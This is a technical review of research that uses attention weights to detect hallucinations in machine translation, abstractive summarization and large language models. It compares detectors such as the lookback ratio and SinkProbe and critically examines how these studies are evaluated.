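A summarizer can produce unsupported content in at least two ways. It may stop drawing on the source and write fluent but largely unrelated text, in which case the attention weights should look abnormal. Or it may find the right passage and misreport it, as when a summary of the Harwick article states that Mayor Bell opposed the library's closure. The weights may then look the same as they would for a correct sentence.

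Most of the evidence about the first case comes from machine translation, where failures can be more extreme. One German-to-English model translated a sentence about moving into a room, opening the windows and enjoying the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Guerreiro and colleagues used cross-attention to build detectors for such translations, and Onyshchuk and colleagues later tried the same approach on summaries.

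### Measuring how abnormal attention is

Guerreiro and colleagues reduce each translation to its step-averaged attention and measure how far this is from a normal distribution of attention. They use the Wasserstein distance, which comes from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport. Think of the attention weights as piles of sand on the source words. A transport plan γ(i, j) specifies how much sand to move from word i to word j so that the first set of piles becomes the second, and c(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit of sand that way. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

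W = minimum over all plans of the sum of γ(i, j) · c(i, j)

Suppose the step-averaged attention on "council", "closes" and "library" is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). To turn this into an even distribution, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), we move 0.233 from "council" to each of the other two words. If we count only the amount moved, the distance between the distributions is 0.467, which is the measure of focus from the section on computing cumulative attention. If we multiply each amount by the number of positions it moves, the distance is 0.233 × 1 + 0.233 × 2 = 0.7. For attention that peaks on the middle word, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the distance is 0.467 either way, because no attention has to move more than one position.

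The first detector uses the flat cost and the even distribution. A high score means that a few source tokens received most of the attention. But good translations don't spread their attention evenly either, so the second detector compares a translation with real examples, using the position-based cost:

1. It stores the step-averaged attention of 250,000 translations that an automatic quality measure, COMET, rated highly.
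2. For a new translation, it selects up to 1,000 stored ones of similar length.
3. It computes the distance to each of these and averages the four smallest.

A translation therefore scores low if its attention resembles that of a few good translations, even if it differs from most of them. A third detector uses the first score when it exceeds those of 99.9% of the good translations, and the second score otherwise.

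### Which translations the detectors catch

The test data contain 3,415 German-to-English translations, and the attention weights come from the model that produced them. Annotators labelled 118 translations as fully detached from their source, 90 as strongly detached and 86 as repetitive. Another 1,073 have ordinary errors, and 2,048 are correct. The table gives AUROC for each kind of hallucination. For comparison, it includes the older rule that counts source words with total attention below 0.2, the translation model's average log-probability for the translation, and LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences across languages.

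| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even attention | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Combination of the two | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Share of words below 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Model's own probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

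Fully detached translations are easy to detect by almost any method, including the model's own probability, which doesn't use attention weights. Attention adds most for repetitive translations, where the comparison with good translations clearly beats the model's probability. Part of this advantage may come from length, since repetition makes a translation unusually long for its source. Without the length filter, the second detector's overall AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.81.

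Even the combined detector would have to flag 48% of the other translations to catch 90% of the hallucinations, which means about 1,480 false alarms for 265 hits. For fully detached translations alone, it would raise about one false alarm per hit.

The detector also misses some severe errors. When the model copied the German sentence instead of translating it, attention moved along the source word by word, as it does in a good translation. The detector also often missed mild repetitions such as "flexible and unmistakable in design and design", because one extra word hardly changes an average over the whole sentence.

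Ordinary mistranslations seem to have fairly normal attention. When Guerreiro and colleagues filled the reference set with translations of any quality, the second detector's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. They conclude that attention in hallucinations differs from attention in most other translations, including incorrect ones. This is discouraging for summarization, where a typical error is a wrong name or an added detail in an otherwise reasonable sentence.

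### The same detector on other translation models

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested two other language pairs. They counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators gave it the lowest possible quality score. In Romanian-to-English translation, where almost all the hallucinations were fully detached, the distance from even attention reached an AUROC of 0.99. In Nepali-to-English, where almost all were repetitive, the distance from good translations reached 0.90, though only 30 translations counted as hallucinations.

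*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) ran a larger test of the attention detector. Professional translators annotated hallucinations and omissions in translations by the multilingual model NLLB-200, covering 18 translation directions. The paper reproduced the original German-to-English result on the original data, but on its own data the detector did little better than guessing at finding hallucinations.

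*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for each translation direction, using a version of AUROC that also requires severe errors to rank above mild ones. For hallucinations, the attention detector averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, while the model's own probability averaged 0.79.

Dale and colleagues suggest that the detector may fail because NLLB-200 gives a lot of attention to the end-of-sequence token whatever it is translating, but removing that token from the calculation didn't help much. Another possible reason is that HalOmi includes translations with only one or two invented words, while the original dataset consists of more serious failures. Whatever the reason, a detector that works well on one translation model can be nearly useless on another. Dale and colleagues call attention "very fragile" as a guide to translation quality.

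The same detector was better at finding omissions, averaging 0.70 and ranging from 0.55 to 0.89. According to Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, many of HalOmi's omissions are translations that stopped too early. In such cases, the end of the source probably received unusually little attention. This advantage is unlikely to carry over to summaries, which don't need to cover their whole source.

### Losing touch with the source and misusing it

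Onyshchuk and colleagues returned to the original German-to-English translations and examined all six decoder layers. They also added a detector called routing consistency, which finds the source token with the largest weight at each step and measures how much this token varies over the translation. It uses entropy:

H = −(sum of p(i) · log p(i))

where p(i) is the share of steps at which token i has the largest weight. If the same token always has it, H is 0. If three tokens have it equally often, H is 1.10, using natural logarithms. Translations without a labelled hallucination averaged 1.77 in the third layer, which is about as varied as six tokens taking equal turns. In fully detached translations, H was close to 0 in every layer, so the decoder's strongest attention stayed on a single token while it wrote the entire sentence.

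| Detector (average over layers) | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even attention | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Routing consistency | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |

The routing consistency detector was no better than guessing at finding repetitive translations. We might expect it to catch them if the decoder's attention stayed fixed on one source word while it repeated a phrase, so that doesn't usually happen in this model.

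The measure in the first row differs from the first detector of Guerreiro and colleagues in three ways. Onyshchuk and colleagues average over all six decoder layers instead of using only the last, measure each step before averaging, and use the position-based cost. Because of this cost, their measure of concentration also depends on where the attention falls. In a long sentence, attention entirely on the last token scores about twice as high as attention entirely on the middle one. Full stops and end-of-sequence tokens come last, so a high score may partly reflect attention to these tokens.

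The abnormal pattern also appears early. In an average translation, attention moves quickly around the source for the first quarter of the steps and then becomes more concentrated, whereas in hallucinated translations it is concentrated from the first step. Onyshchuk and colleagues suggest that a detector could therefore flag a hallucination before the translation is complete, but they didn't test one.

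Their "confirmed-correct" comparison group includes flawed translations. It has 2,882 translations, but Guerreiro and colleagues count only 2,048 correct ones in the same data, so at least 834 must have other errors. This doesn't undermine the results for detached translations, but it means that the detectors separate hallucinations from a mixture of good and flawed translations.

Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the differences in the scores by distinguishing retrieval failure, where the decoder doesn't draw on the relevant parts of the source, from content misuse, where it attends to them but gets the content wrong. A fully detached translation is the clearest case of retrieval failure, while a strongly detached one still has some connection to the source. They argue that unsupported summaries mostly result from misuse, so measures of attention concentration can't detect them.

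This distinction differs from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, which concerns only the text. The claim that Bell opposed the closure is an intrinsic error and could easily be a case of misuse. "90-year-old library" is an extrinsic error, but the decoder may have attended to the right word, "library", and added an age it associated with such buildings. Extrinsic content therefore does not prove that the model was not attending to the source.

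### Testing the detectors on summaries

Onyshchuk and colleagues tested the approach on 558 CNN/DailyMail and 558 XSum summaries from the merged AggreFact collection. They computed attention with two versions of T5 and compared the results with those of MiniCheck, a language model trained to check statements against a source. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
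|---|---|---|
| Attention in T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Attention in Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Onyshchuk and colleagues describe the attention detector as better than chance but limited because it can't detect content misuse. The experiment supports the first claim only weakly and doesn't test the second.

One problem is that they chose the thresholds on the same summaries they used for the evaluation. Only about 57 of the CNN/DailyMail summaries, or about 10%, are unsupported. With so few errors, random scores would average about 54% with the best threshold, and would reach 57.2% or more roughly one time in eight. The XSum result is harder to attribute to luck. If about half of those summaries are unsupported, random scores would average about 53% and very rarely reach 57.6%.

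Another experiment avoided this problem by training a classifier on the attention measures for CNN/DailyMail and testing it on XSum. Its balanced accuracy was 44.2%, worse than guessing, so any pattern it learned from CNN/DailyMail was useless or misleading on XSum.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the detector should flag. Its method section treats low concentration as the warning sign, although the hallucinated translations had higher concentration than the others. Its discussion describes overly concentrated attention in bad translations and more diffuse attention in unsupported CNN/DailyMail summaries. It isn't clear whether the summary detector flagged high or low concentration. If the researchers could choose between the two after seeing the results, random scores would average about 56% on CNN/DailyMail and reach 57.2% about one time in four.

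The most serious problem is that the attention apparently comes from the wrong models. AggreFact's summaries come from many systems, and two different T5 models scored the same summaries, so they must have processed text that other systems had already written. T5's attention can't show whether the original summarizer had stopped drawing on the article. In the translation experiments, by contrast, the attention came from the model that produced the translations.

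The weak results therefore have several possible explanations. Unsupported summaries may result from content misuse. The original model's attention may have contained a signal that T5's lacks. Averaging could also hide the signal, since one wrong name affects only a few decoding steps. Finally, Dale and colleagues found that the detector can fail on translations from a different model, so its failure here may have nothing to do with summarization.

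To support their account, Onyshchuk and colleagues note that the summary result is lower than the 0.629 for strongly detached translations. But the summary result is a balanced accuracy, and 0.629 is an AUROC. If the scores for errors and non-errors have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.629 corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of about 59%. This is close to the 57.4% average for T5-base, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether summaries are harder.

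They also compared 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries by T5-base and found no difference in concentration in any layer between those with high and low ROUGE scores. This is further evidence that concentration is a poor guide to a summary's overall quality. However, a summary can have a low ROUGE score even if the source supports everything in it.

A better test of the account would be to examine the attention weights at the step where the original model generated an unsupported word. The weights should fall on the relevant source words about as often as they do for correct statements if the error was content misuse, and elsewhere if it was retrieval failure.

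### Looking for individual unsupported words

Marfurt and Henderson came closer to such a test. They used BART's own attention as it summarized CNN/DailyMail articles, and they scored each word separately. Their detector first identifies which parts of the summary BART copied from the article, then uses different signals for copied and uncopied words.

The first matches between summary and source tokens come from cross-attention. Two tokens match if they are identical and the source token is among the four with the largest attention weights. Using only the largest weight wouldn't be enough, because it often falls on the start symbol. Marfurt and Henderson averaged the attention heads in layers 10 and 11 of the 12-layer decoder, where attention follows copied passages most clearly. Marfurt (2023) adds in *Interpretable Representation Learning and Evaluation for Abstractive Summarization* that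 they traced the finished summary back through beam search to get its attention weights.

The detector then uses neighbouring words to fill the gaps. If "lived" matches source position 40 and "in" matches position 41, both imply that the next word, "a", should match position 42. The detector checks up to three tokens on each side and accepts a match if at least half of them imply the same position.

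The detector scores each uncopied word by BART's uncertainty when choosing it, measured as the entropy H of the probabilities BART assigns to all possible next words. The score is 1 / (H + 1), so a low score means high uncertainty and a greater chance of hallucination. BART is often uncertain about the first word of an invented phrase but confident about the rest. For example, "Trafford" is easy to predict after "Old". The detector therefore gives every word in such a phrase the score of its first word.

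Each word is also assigned the share of tokens in its sentence that match the source. A low share suggests that BART wrote much of the sentence without copying from the article.

In one example, BART wrote that Everton would face Manchester United "at Old Trafford on Sunday", although the article never mentions the stadium. Suppose five of the sentence's nine words match the article. Based on that share, every word gets a hallucination score of 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. If the entropy at the word "at" is 3 bits, the uncertainty score is 0.25, which the detector scales to a hallucination score of 0.73. The detector uses the higher of the two hallucination scores, so "at Old Trafford" gets 0.73 and the copied words get 0.44.

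### Copied words in the wrong combination

BART can copy words from an article and still be wrong if it combines them in a way the article does not. One article mentions a former champion's "gaudy, abandoned mansion" and later says that the boxer Mike Tyson lived in a mansion in Ohio in the 1980s and 1990s. BART wrote that Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion in Ohio". The house is gaudy and abandoned now, but the article doesn't suggest that it was abandoned when he lived there.

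Marfurt and Henderson hoped to find such errors with the encoder's self-attention, which connects source words with one another. For two copied segments A and B, they add up the attention from each word in A to each word in B and the attention in the opposite direction. They then divide the sum by twice the number of word pairs:

association(A, B) = (attention from A to B + attention from B to A) / (2 · |A| · |B|)

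If the encoder connects two passages only weakly, a summary that joins them may be wrong. In the Tyson sentence, the segment "gaudy, abandoned mansion" had the weakest association with the other segments. But this did not work as a general method, so the final detector omits the association score.

The next table gives the final detector's PR-AUC on the two word-level collections described earlier. Word matching flags words that don't appear in the article. The trained checker is a language model trained on artificial errors. The score for guessing is the share of words that are errors.

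| Data | Errors | Final detector | Word matching | Trained checker | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | All | 0.178 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| FRANK | Extrinsic | 0.349 | 0.091 | 0.128 | 0.002 |
| FRANK | Intrinsic | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| TLHD-CNNDM | All | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.325 | 0.142 |
| TLHD-CNNDM | Extrinsic | 0.344 | 0.276 | 0.313 | 0.121 |
| TLHD-CNNDM | Intrinsic | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.028 |

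The detector finds extrinsic hallucinations better than the two alternatives, by a wide margin on FRANK. It barely detects intrinsic hallucinations. Its PR-AUC of 0.012 on FRANK equals that of word matching, and on average only about one in 80 words it flags is a real error. On TLHD-CNNDM, its AUROC for intrinsic hallucinations is 0.529, just above guessing.

The detector's design makes this failure almost inevitable, because without the association score it gives all the copied words in a sentence the same score and can't tell which of them is wrong. The detector treats 84% of the intrinsic hallucinations in FRANK as copied words, and 57% of those in TLHD-CNNDM.

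### What attention contributes to the detector

Marfurt and Henderson also tested each score separately. The table gives PR-AUC for all hallucinations.

| Scores used | FRANK | TLHD-CNNDM |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention (association) | 0.005 | 0.144 |
| Share of the sentence that matches the source | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| Uncertainty | 0.069 | 0.320 |
| Matching share and uncertainty (final detector) | 0.178 | 0.350 |
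| All three | 0.039 | 0.169 |
| Guessing | 0.004 | 0.142 |

The association score did hardly better than guessing, and adding it made the detector much worse. Marfurt and Henderson attribute the drop to how they combine the scores. They scale all three to between 0 and 1 and take the highest hallucination score for each word. But the scores are distributed differently within that range, so the association score often overrides the others.

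On FRANK, the matching share alone beat the final detector. This may be because BART sometimes writes whole sentences unrelated to the article, which Marfurt and Henderson suspect it learned from flaws in the training data. Such a sentence has a low matching share, so the detector can flag all its words at once. FRANK has only 26 extrinsic hallucinated words, so a few such sentences could strongly affect the result. These sentences are also the closest equivalent in summarization to a fully detached translation, the kind of error that attention reveals best.

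It is unclear how much of this success is due to attention. The uncertainty score doesn't use attention weights. The matching share does, but it also requires the summary word and the source word to be identical, which a program can check without looking inside the model. The word-matching baseline used only the text and did worse, but it scored words rather than sentences. A fairer comparison would be to calculate the matching share from word overlap alone, then test whether adding attention improves it.

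The method also depends on copying. Marfurt and Henderson don't expect it to work on XSum, where summaries reuse less of the article and models learn to routinely add unsupported details. Even a supported summary would normally have a low matching share there.

The poor result for the association score is less conclusive than it looks because Marfurt and Henderson designed the score to find wrong combinations of copied words but evaluated it on all hallucinations. The score can assess only 19% of the hallucinated words in TLHD-CNNDM, so even a perfect version would have missed the rest. They did not report how well the score separates wrong copied words from correct ones. That result would show whether the encoder's attention contains any useful information about errors such as the one in the Tyson summary.

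## Do attention-based diagnostics work in large language models?

Most large language models have no encoder, so the encoder-decoder detectors from the previous section can't be applied to them unchanged. Researchers have instead tested whether errors can be detected from how a model divides its attention between the source and the text it has already generated. This requires access to the model's internals, so they have used open models, mostly with 3 to 13 billion parameters, rather than the leading commercial systems.

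### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector from this division of attention. At each decoding step, they take the average attention weight per source token and the average weight per token of the text written so far. For each head, they compute

lookback ratio = average on source / (average on source + average on own text)

Suppose a source has 800 tokens, and a head gives it 60% of its attention and gives the other 40% to the 50 summary tokens written so far. The average attention per token is 0.00075 for the source and 0.008 for the summary, so the ratio of source to summary is 0.09. If the head still splits its attention 60 to 40 when the summary has 150 tokens, the ratio rises to 0.28, because more tokens share the 40%. The ratio therefore depends partly on the position in the summary.

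Llama-2-7B, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads and so produces 1,024 ratios per step. The detector averages each head's ratios over a stretch of text and passes the results to a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier:

P(supported) = σ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄r₁₀₂₄ + b)

Here r₁ to r₁₀₂₄ are the averaged ratios, and σ turns the total into a probability. The classifier learns the coefficients w and the constant b from labelled examples.

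For those examples, Llama-2 summarized 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and answered 2,655 search questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. The attention came from the same model that wrote the text, which avoids a serious problem with the T5 experiment in the previous section.

The next table gives AUROC for detectors trained on one task and tested on the other. "Marked spans" means the detector receives the exact boundaries of each error. "Windows" means it scores every run of eight tokens without being given the errors' starting points. One comparison classifier uses hidden states, the vectors that the model computes at each position. The other is a text checker that uses no internal data from the model.

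| Detector | Questions to summaries, marked spans | Summaries to questions, marked spans | Questions to summaries, windows | Summaries to questions, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states (layer 28) | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Text checker | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

The scores for marked spans overstate how well the method works. The correct spans were entire error-free responses, or all the text before the first error or after the last one, so they probably differ from the errors in length and position. The ratio varies with position even when an attention head's behaviour doesn't. The scores for windows are closer to what a user would get, because a user wouldn't know in advance where the errors are.

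When training and test examples came from the same task, hidden states did better than lookback ratios on windows (0.97 against 0.87 for question answering). But the performance of hidden states fell far more when the task changed, so attention's advantage in this study was that its patterns carried over better to new material.

### Who labelled the errors?

Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the errors in their training and test data. To check its verdicts, they showed people 70 XSum summaries with GPT-4o's judgement of each. Three people reviewed each summary, and the majority accepted 68 of the 70 judgements. This is weaker evidence than independent labels, because people who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it. Matys and colleagues also used GPT-4o. One expert annotated 75 examples for them, and they report a κ of 0.7, which is good but far from perfect agreement.

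Results from three teams suggest that the labels depend heavily on the set-up. All three asked GPT-4o to judge Llama-2-7B's summaries of about 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries error-free in Chuang and colleagues' study and 74.4% in Matys and colleagues', but only 21.4% in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Different articles can't explain such large gaps in samples of this size. The teams may have used different summary prompts or versions of Llama-2. But the first and third teams gave GPT-4o the same judging instructions, and their results still differ by 28 percentage points. A detector's AUROC in these studies measures how well it predicts GPT-4o's labels, and may not reflect how well it finds the errors that people would mark.

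### Testing the detector on new tasks

Matys and colleagues retrained the lookback detector and compared it with their own detector, which sums each head's attention on the source at each step. They count only the passage as the source, whereas the lookback ratio also includes the instructions and the question. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2 on windows of eight tokens. HotPotQA is a second question-answering dataset.

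| Detector | Questions to XSum | Questions to CNN/DailyMail | Summaries to HotPotQA | Summaries to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Summed attention, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |
| Summed attention, selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states (layer 24) | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.628 |

The lookback detector did almost no better than guessing when it was trained on summaries and tested on questions, although the original paper reports 0.660 for this direction. Chuang and colleagues' published classifiers did no better (0.506 on both datasets). Matys and colleagues suspect that including the whole prompt makes the ratio sensitive to changes in wording, but they didn't test this separately.

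Summed attention scores highest in every column only with selected heads, and those scores are probably too optimistic, as noted earlier. With all the heads, it does worse than the lookback ratio on XSum and slightly better on CNN/DailyMail. Its advantage on questions doesn't depend on selecting heads.

Attention can still improve error detection when combined with other signals. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the internals of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Adding attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset and never significantly lowered it. They also found ways to compute such features without storing the full attention matrix, which makes the features more practical to use with FlashAttention. But the Qwen3 models were proxies for the model that wrote the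 text, so their attention can't explain the errors.

### Would a simple sum do as well?

Matys and colleagues also tried three more elaborate measures, which were how widely each head spreads its attention over the source, how similar the heads in a layer are to one another, and how far each head is from its layer's average. They recommend the plain sum as the default because it was the most stable across models and the fastest to compute, although the third measure did better on Llama-3.1 and Phi-3.5. So for many purposes, the amount of attention on the source seems about as informative as its distribution.

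Their sum still needs a trained classifier to weight the heads. Yan and colleagues tested a score that needs no training. It uses the same averaged weights as their method for linking summary sentences to the source. They score each summary token by the share of its attention on the source sentence it attends to most, then pool the token scores into one score for each summary sentence.

They applied this to summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. The summaries came from Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the source supported each summary sentence. The table gives AUROC for several ways of pooling the token scores. The last row shows a baseline that only measures how similar each summary sentence is to its closest source sentence.

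| Score | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.518 | 0.767 |
| Maximum | 0.586 | 0.727 |
| Median | 0.476 | 0.763 |
| Minimum | 0.451 | 0.752 |
| Text similarity | 0.697 | 0.764 |

The average works best for HuatuoGPT but is nearly useless for Qwen3, where only the maximum is noticeably better than guessing. Someone applying the score to a third model would need labelled examples to know which to use, so the method isn't entirely training-free. The text baseline performs as well as attention on HuatuoGPT and clearly better on Qwen3.

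Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes attention more informative. Two models are too few to establish this, particularly since they belong to different generations of the Qwen family. The main results also combine radiology reports and conversations, so differences in length or error rate between the two could have affected the scores.

Even so, the HuatuoGPT score could be useful for deciding what to check. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of the model's sentences raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. There were 3,000 sentences, so about 490 of the 600 withheld were not fully supported. About 660 such sentences remained in the summaries, so a clinician couldn't safely skip checking the rest.

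*AgenticSum* uses an even simpler score, the share of attention on the source, averaged over heads and over the tokens of a sentence. It flags a sentence if this share is below a threshold or if the separate language-model check finds no support for the sentence. That check is needed to catch content misuse, such as the false statement about Mayor Bell, because the share could be high in those cases.

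The source's share of attention tends to fall as a summary grows, so a fixed threshold is also more likely to flag late sentences, whether or not they are wrong.

The paper's main results are for the whole system, which also shortens the source and rewrites flagged sentences. In a survey using three clinical notes, 23 people rated the severity of hallucinations at 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5 for the first drafts and 1.9 to 2.1 for the revised summaries. The separate support check could account for all of this improvement.

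To shorten the source, the system scores each sentence by processing it alone, adding up all the attention weights between its tokens, and dividing by the number of heads and tokens. Each token's weights add up to 1, so the published formula gives every sentence a score of exactly 1. The software may calculate something else, since it does rank the sentences. Attention summed over all positions is fixed in advance, so only its distribution across those positions can be informative.

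Selective sampling can also bias comparisons of attention between parts of a source. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) measures the average attention on each section of software bug reports. The section on how to reproduce the bug received less attention than the section on expected behaviour, and the paper reports that sections with less attention are more prone to hallucination. But it favoured low-attention sections when building its hallucination dataset, which may partly explain why it found more errors there.

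### Errors near the end of long summaries

If a model's attention gradually shifts from the source to its own text, errors should become more common as a summary goes on. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* tested this with four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries were up to 30% of the length of their articles. No people labelled the errors; instead, one language model split each sentence into separate facts, and another scored how well the article supported each fact.

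Support usually fell in the last fifth of a summary. For 8,000-token articles, the main text gives Llama's average support as 0.72 over the first four fifths and 0.61 in the last. The appendix lists those figures for GPT-4o mini and gives Llama's as 0.76 and 0.67. One of the tables must be mislabelled, but both show the drop. Mistral's long summaries mostly did not show it.

The models also differed in attention: Llama's final sentence was associated with nearly four times as much as its first and middle sentences, while Mistral's three sentences were about equal. The paper interprets this as a shift towards the model's own text. But its description is ambiguous, because the text refers to attention given to the final sentence, while the formulas seem to measure the model's attention as it writes that sentence.

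A contrast between two models can't show that the shift causes the errors. Late sentences may be harder to write because the model has already used the clearest facts. Human-written summaries of news articles did not show the same decline, which suggests that it isn't inherent in summarizing. But people and models write differently in many ways, so this doesn't show that attention is the cause.

The paper also reports tests of several remedies on 7,000-token articles. Summarizing the article in pieces and merging the results raised the score in the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. This fits the attention account, because each piece requires less text, but splitting the article also makes the task easier in other ways. A decoding method designed to make the model follow the source more closely improved the earlier parts but left the last fifth at 0.64. If neglect of the source were the main problem,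 we might expect this method to help most at the end.

The study excluded summaries that repeated sentences or paragraphs, which the models often produced when asked for long outputs. Repetition is therefore still a problem in some language models, but these results can't show whether the same shift in attention contributes to it.

### Attention sinks as a warning sign

The section on computing cumulative attention described attention sinks as a nuisance that analysts often remove. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use them as the signal instead. Their detector, SinkProbe, gives each token a sink score for each head:

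sink score = total attention from the token's own position onwards / number of later positions

This is a form of step-averaged attention that also counts attention between prompt tokens. SinkProbe keeps only the few highest scores for each head and passes them to a logistic regression. It worked best with fewer than ten scores per head.

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models and seven datasets of questions and mathematical problems. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, but usually beat lookback ratios by less than 0.03. None of the tasks was summarization, and the closest was probably SQuAD 2.0, where the questions are about a given passage. SinkProbe scored 0.764 to 0.798 on it, and lookback ratios scored 0.765 to 0.783.

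They also argue that several earlier detectors depend on sinks without being designed to. One method treats attention as a network and analyses its structure, and they show that its features equal the sink score minus the token's attention to itself. Sinks are less closely linked to the lookback ratio. A sink in the model's own text lowers the ratio by drawing attention away from the source, but a sink in the prompt can raise it even when the model isn't making good use of the source. A high lookback ratio therefore doesn't prove that a model is using the relevant facts.

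SinkProbe seems to rely mainly on sinks with large value vectors, whose attention has more effect on the output. This connection held mostly in the middle layers. Binkowski and colleagues describe it as a correlation and recommend testing whether changing the sinks changes the number of hallucinations.

### Can a classifier's score explain an error?

SinkProbe discards the tokens' identities. If the highest scores for one head are 0.70 for the start symbol, 0.08 for a full stop and 0.03 for "library", the classifier receives only these three numbers. It can flag a suspicious answer, but it can't show which part of the source received too little attention. The lookback ratio has the same limitation because it combines the attention to all the source tokens.

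A reader might instead look at which heads led the detector to flag an error, but Chuang and colleagues found that the information is spread across many heads. Their detector, trained on questions and tested on marked spans in summaries, reached an AUROC of 0.712 with the ten most influential heads, 0.828 with 100, and 0.853 with all 1,024. A later paper, *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), keeps only the heads whose ratios differ most between correct and incorrect examples, and reports that this preserves performance. Binkowski and colleagues could reduce SinkProbe to between 38 and 510 features, or 1% to 4% of the original number, with similar results, but even 38 features are a lot to interpret as the reason for one wrong name.

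The signs of the coefficients are also hard to interpret. More attention to the source raises the classifier's confidence that the text is supported for some heads and lowers it for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the first group of heads connects the summary to the source and that the second group keeps it consistent with what the model has already written.

At least some of the negative coefficients may arise because many heads are strongly correlated with one another, as Matys and colleagues found. When two features carry nearly the same information, a linear classifier can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a negative one to correct for it. The negative sign is then weak evidence of what the second head does. In most of the study's datasets, a majority of heads put more attention on the source when the text was supported, which fits this explanation.

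Some detectors are even harder to interpret because they combine attention with other measurements. *TrueBrief* (2026), a system for small summarization models, uses both the lookback ratios of all heads and features from the model's intermediate predictions of the next word. This may help find errors, but a high score could come from either source.

### Redirecting attention

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent errors by changing attention while the model writes. Their method generates eight tokens at a time and scores them with a lookback classifier. If the score is too low, the model writes the passage again with altered attention:

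new weights = softmax(scores + η · d · bias)

The bias favours some positions over others, and η sets the strength of the change. The direction d is +1 for heads that should attend more to the favoured positions, −1 for heads that should attend less, and 0 for heads that should stay unchanged. Because the classifier is linear, d is the sign of the head's coefficient, or 0 if the head has too little influence to be changed. After a limited number of attempts, the method keeps the passage with the best score.

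The table gives the percentage of 1,000 summaries in which GPT-4o found no hallucination.

| Model and dataset | Original attention | Edited attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, XSum | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2, CNN/DailyMail | 21.4% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3, XSum | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| Phi-3, CNN/DailyMail | 20.3% | 22.5% |

Only the first improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain in samples of this size. Llama-2 reached 53.9% on XSum when the method pushed every head in the same direction, and five points more when heads had separate directions. This difference suggests that the signs of the coefficients are not just statistical corrections. It also counts against the simple idea that errors come from too little attention to the source, because the better version pushes some heads away from the source.

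The edits have to be small. In a preliminary test that edited every attention head throughout the summary, ROUGE-1 rose from 24.0 to 24.2 at an edit strength of 1 but fell to 8.3 at a strength of 5. On question answering, strengths above 2 produced nonsense.

It is also unclear which attention the method changes. The bias for the token at position i is 1/i, which Wang and colleagues chose to counteract attention's tendency to fade with distance. If positions are counted from the start of the input, as the formula suggests, an edit at strength 1 multiplies the first token's weight by 2.7 before rescaling, but the hundredth token's by only 1.01. Most of the change would then fall on the start symbol and the opening words of the prompt, which are common attention sinks. An even bias over the whole source tests attention to the article more directly, and it reached only 54.3% on XSum.

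The improvement may also come from choosing between drafts. Chuang and colleagues had the same model write eight random versions of each eight-token passage and kept the one with the best lookback score. This raised the share of XSum summaries without hallucinations from 49.0% to 58.6%, almost as much as editing, without changing the attention computation. Choosing with a text checker that ignores attention worked about as well (59.0%). Editing was seven times faster than choosing between eight versions, which matters in practice but doesn't show what causes the errors.

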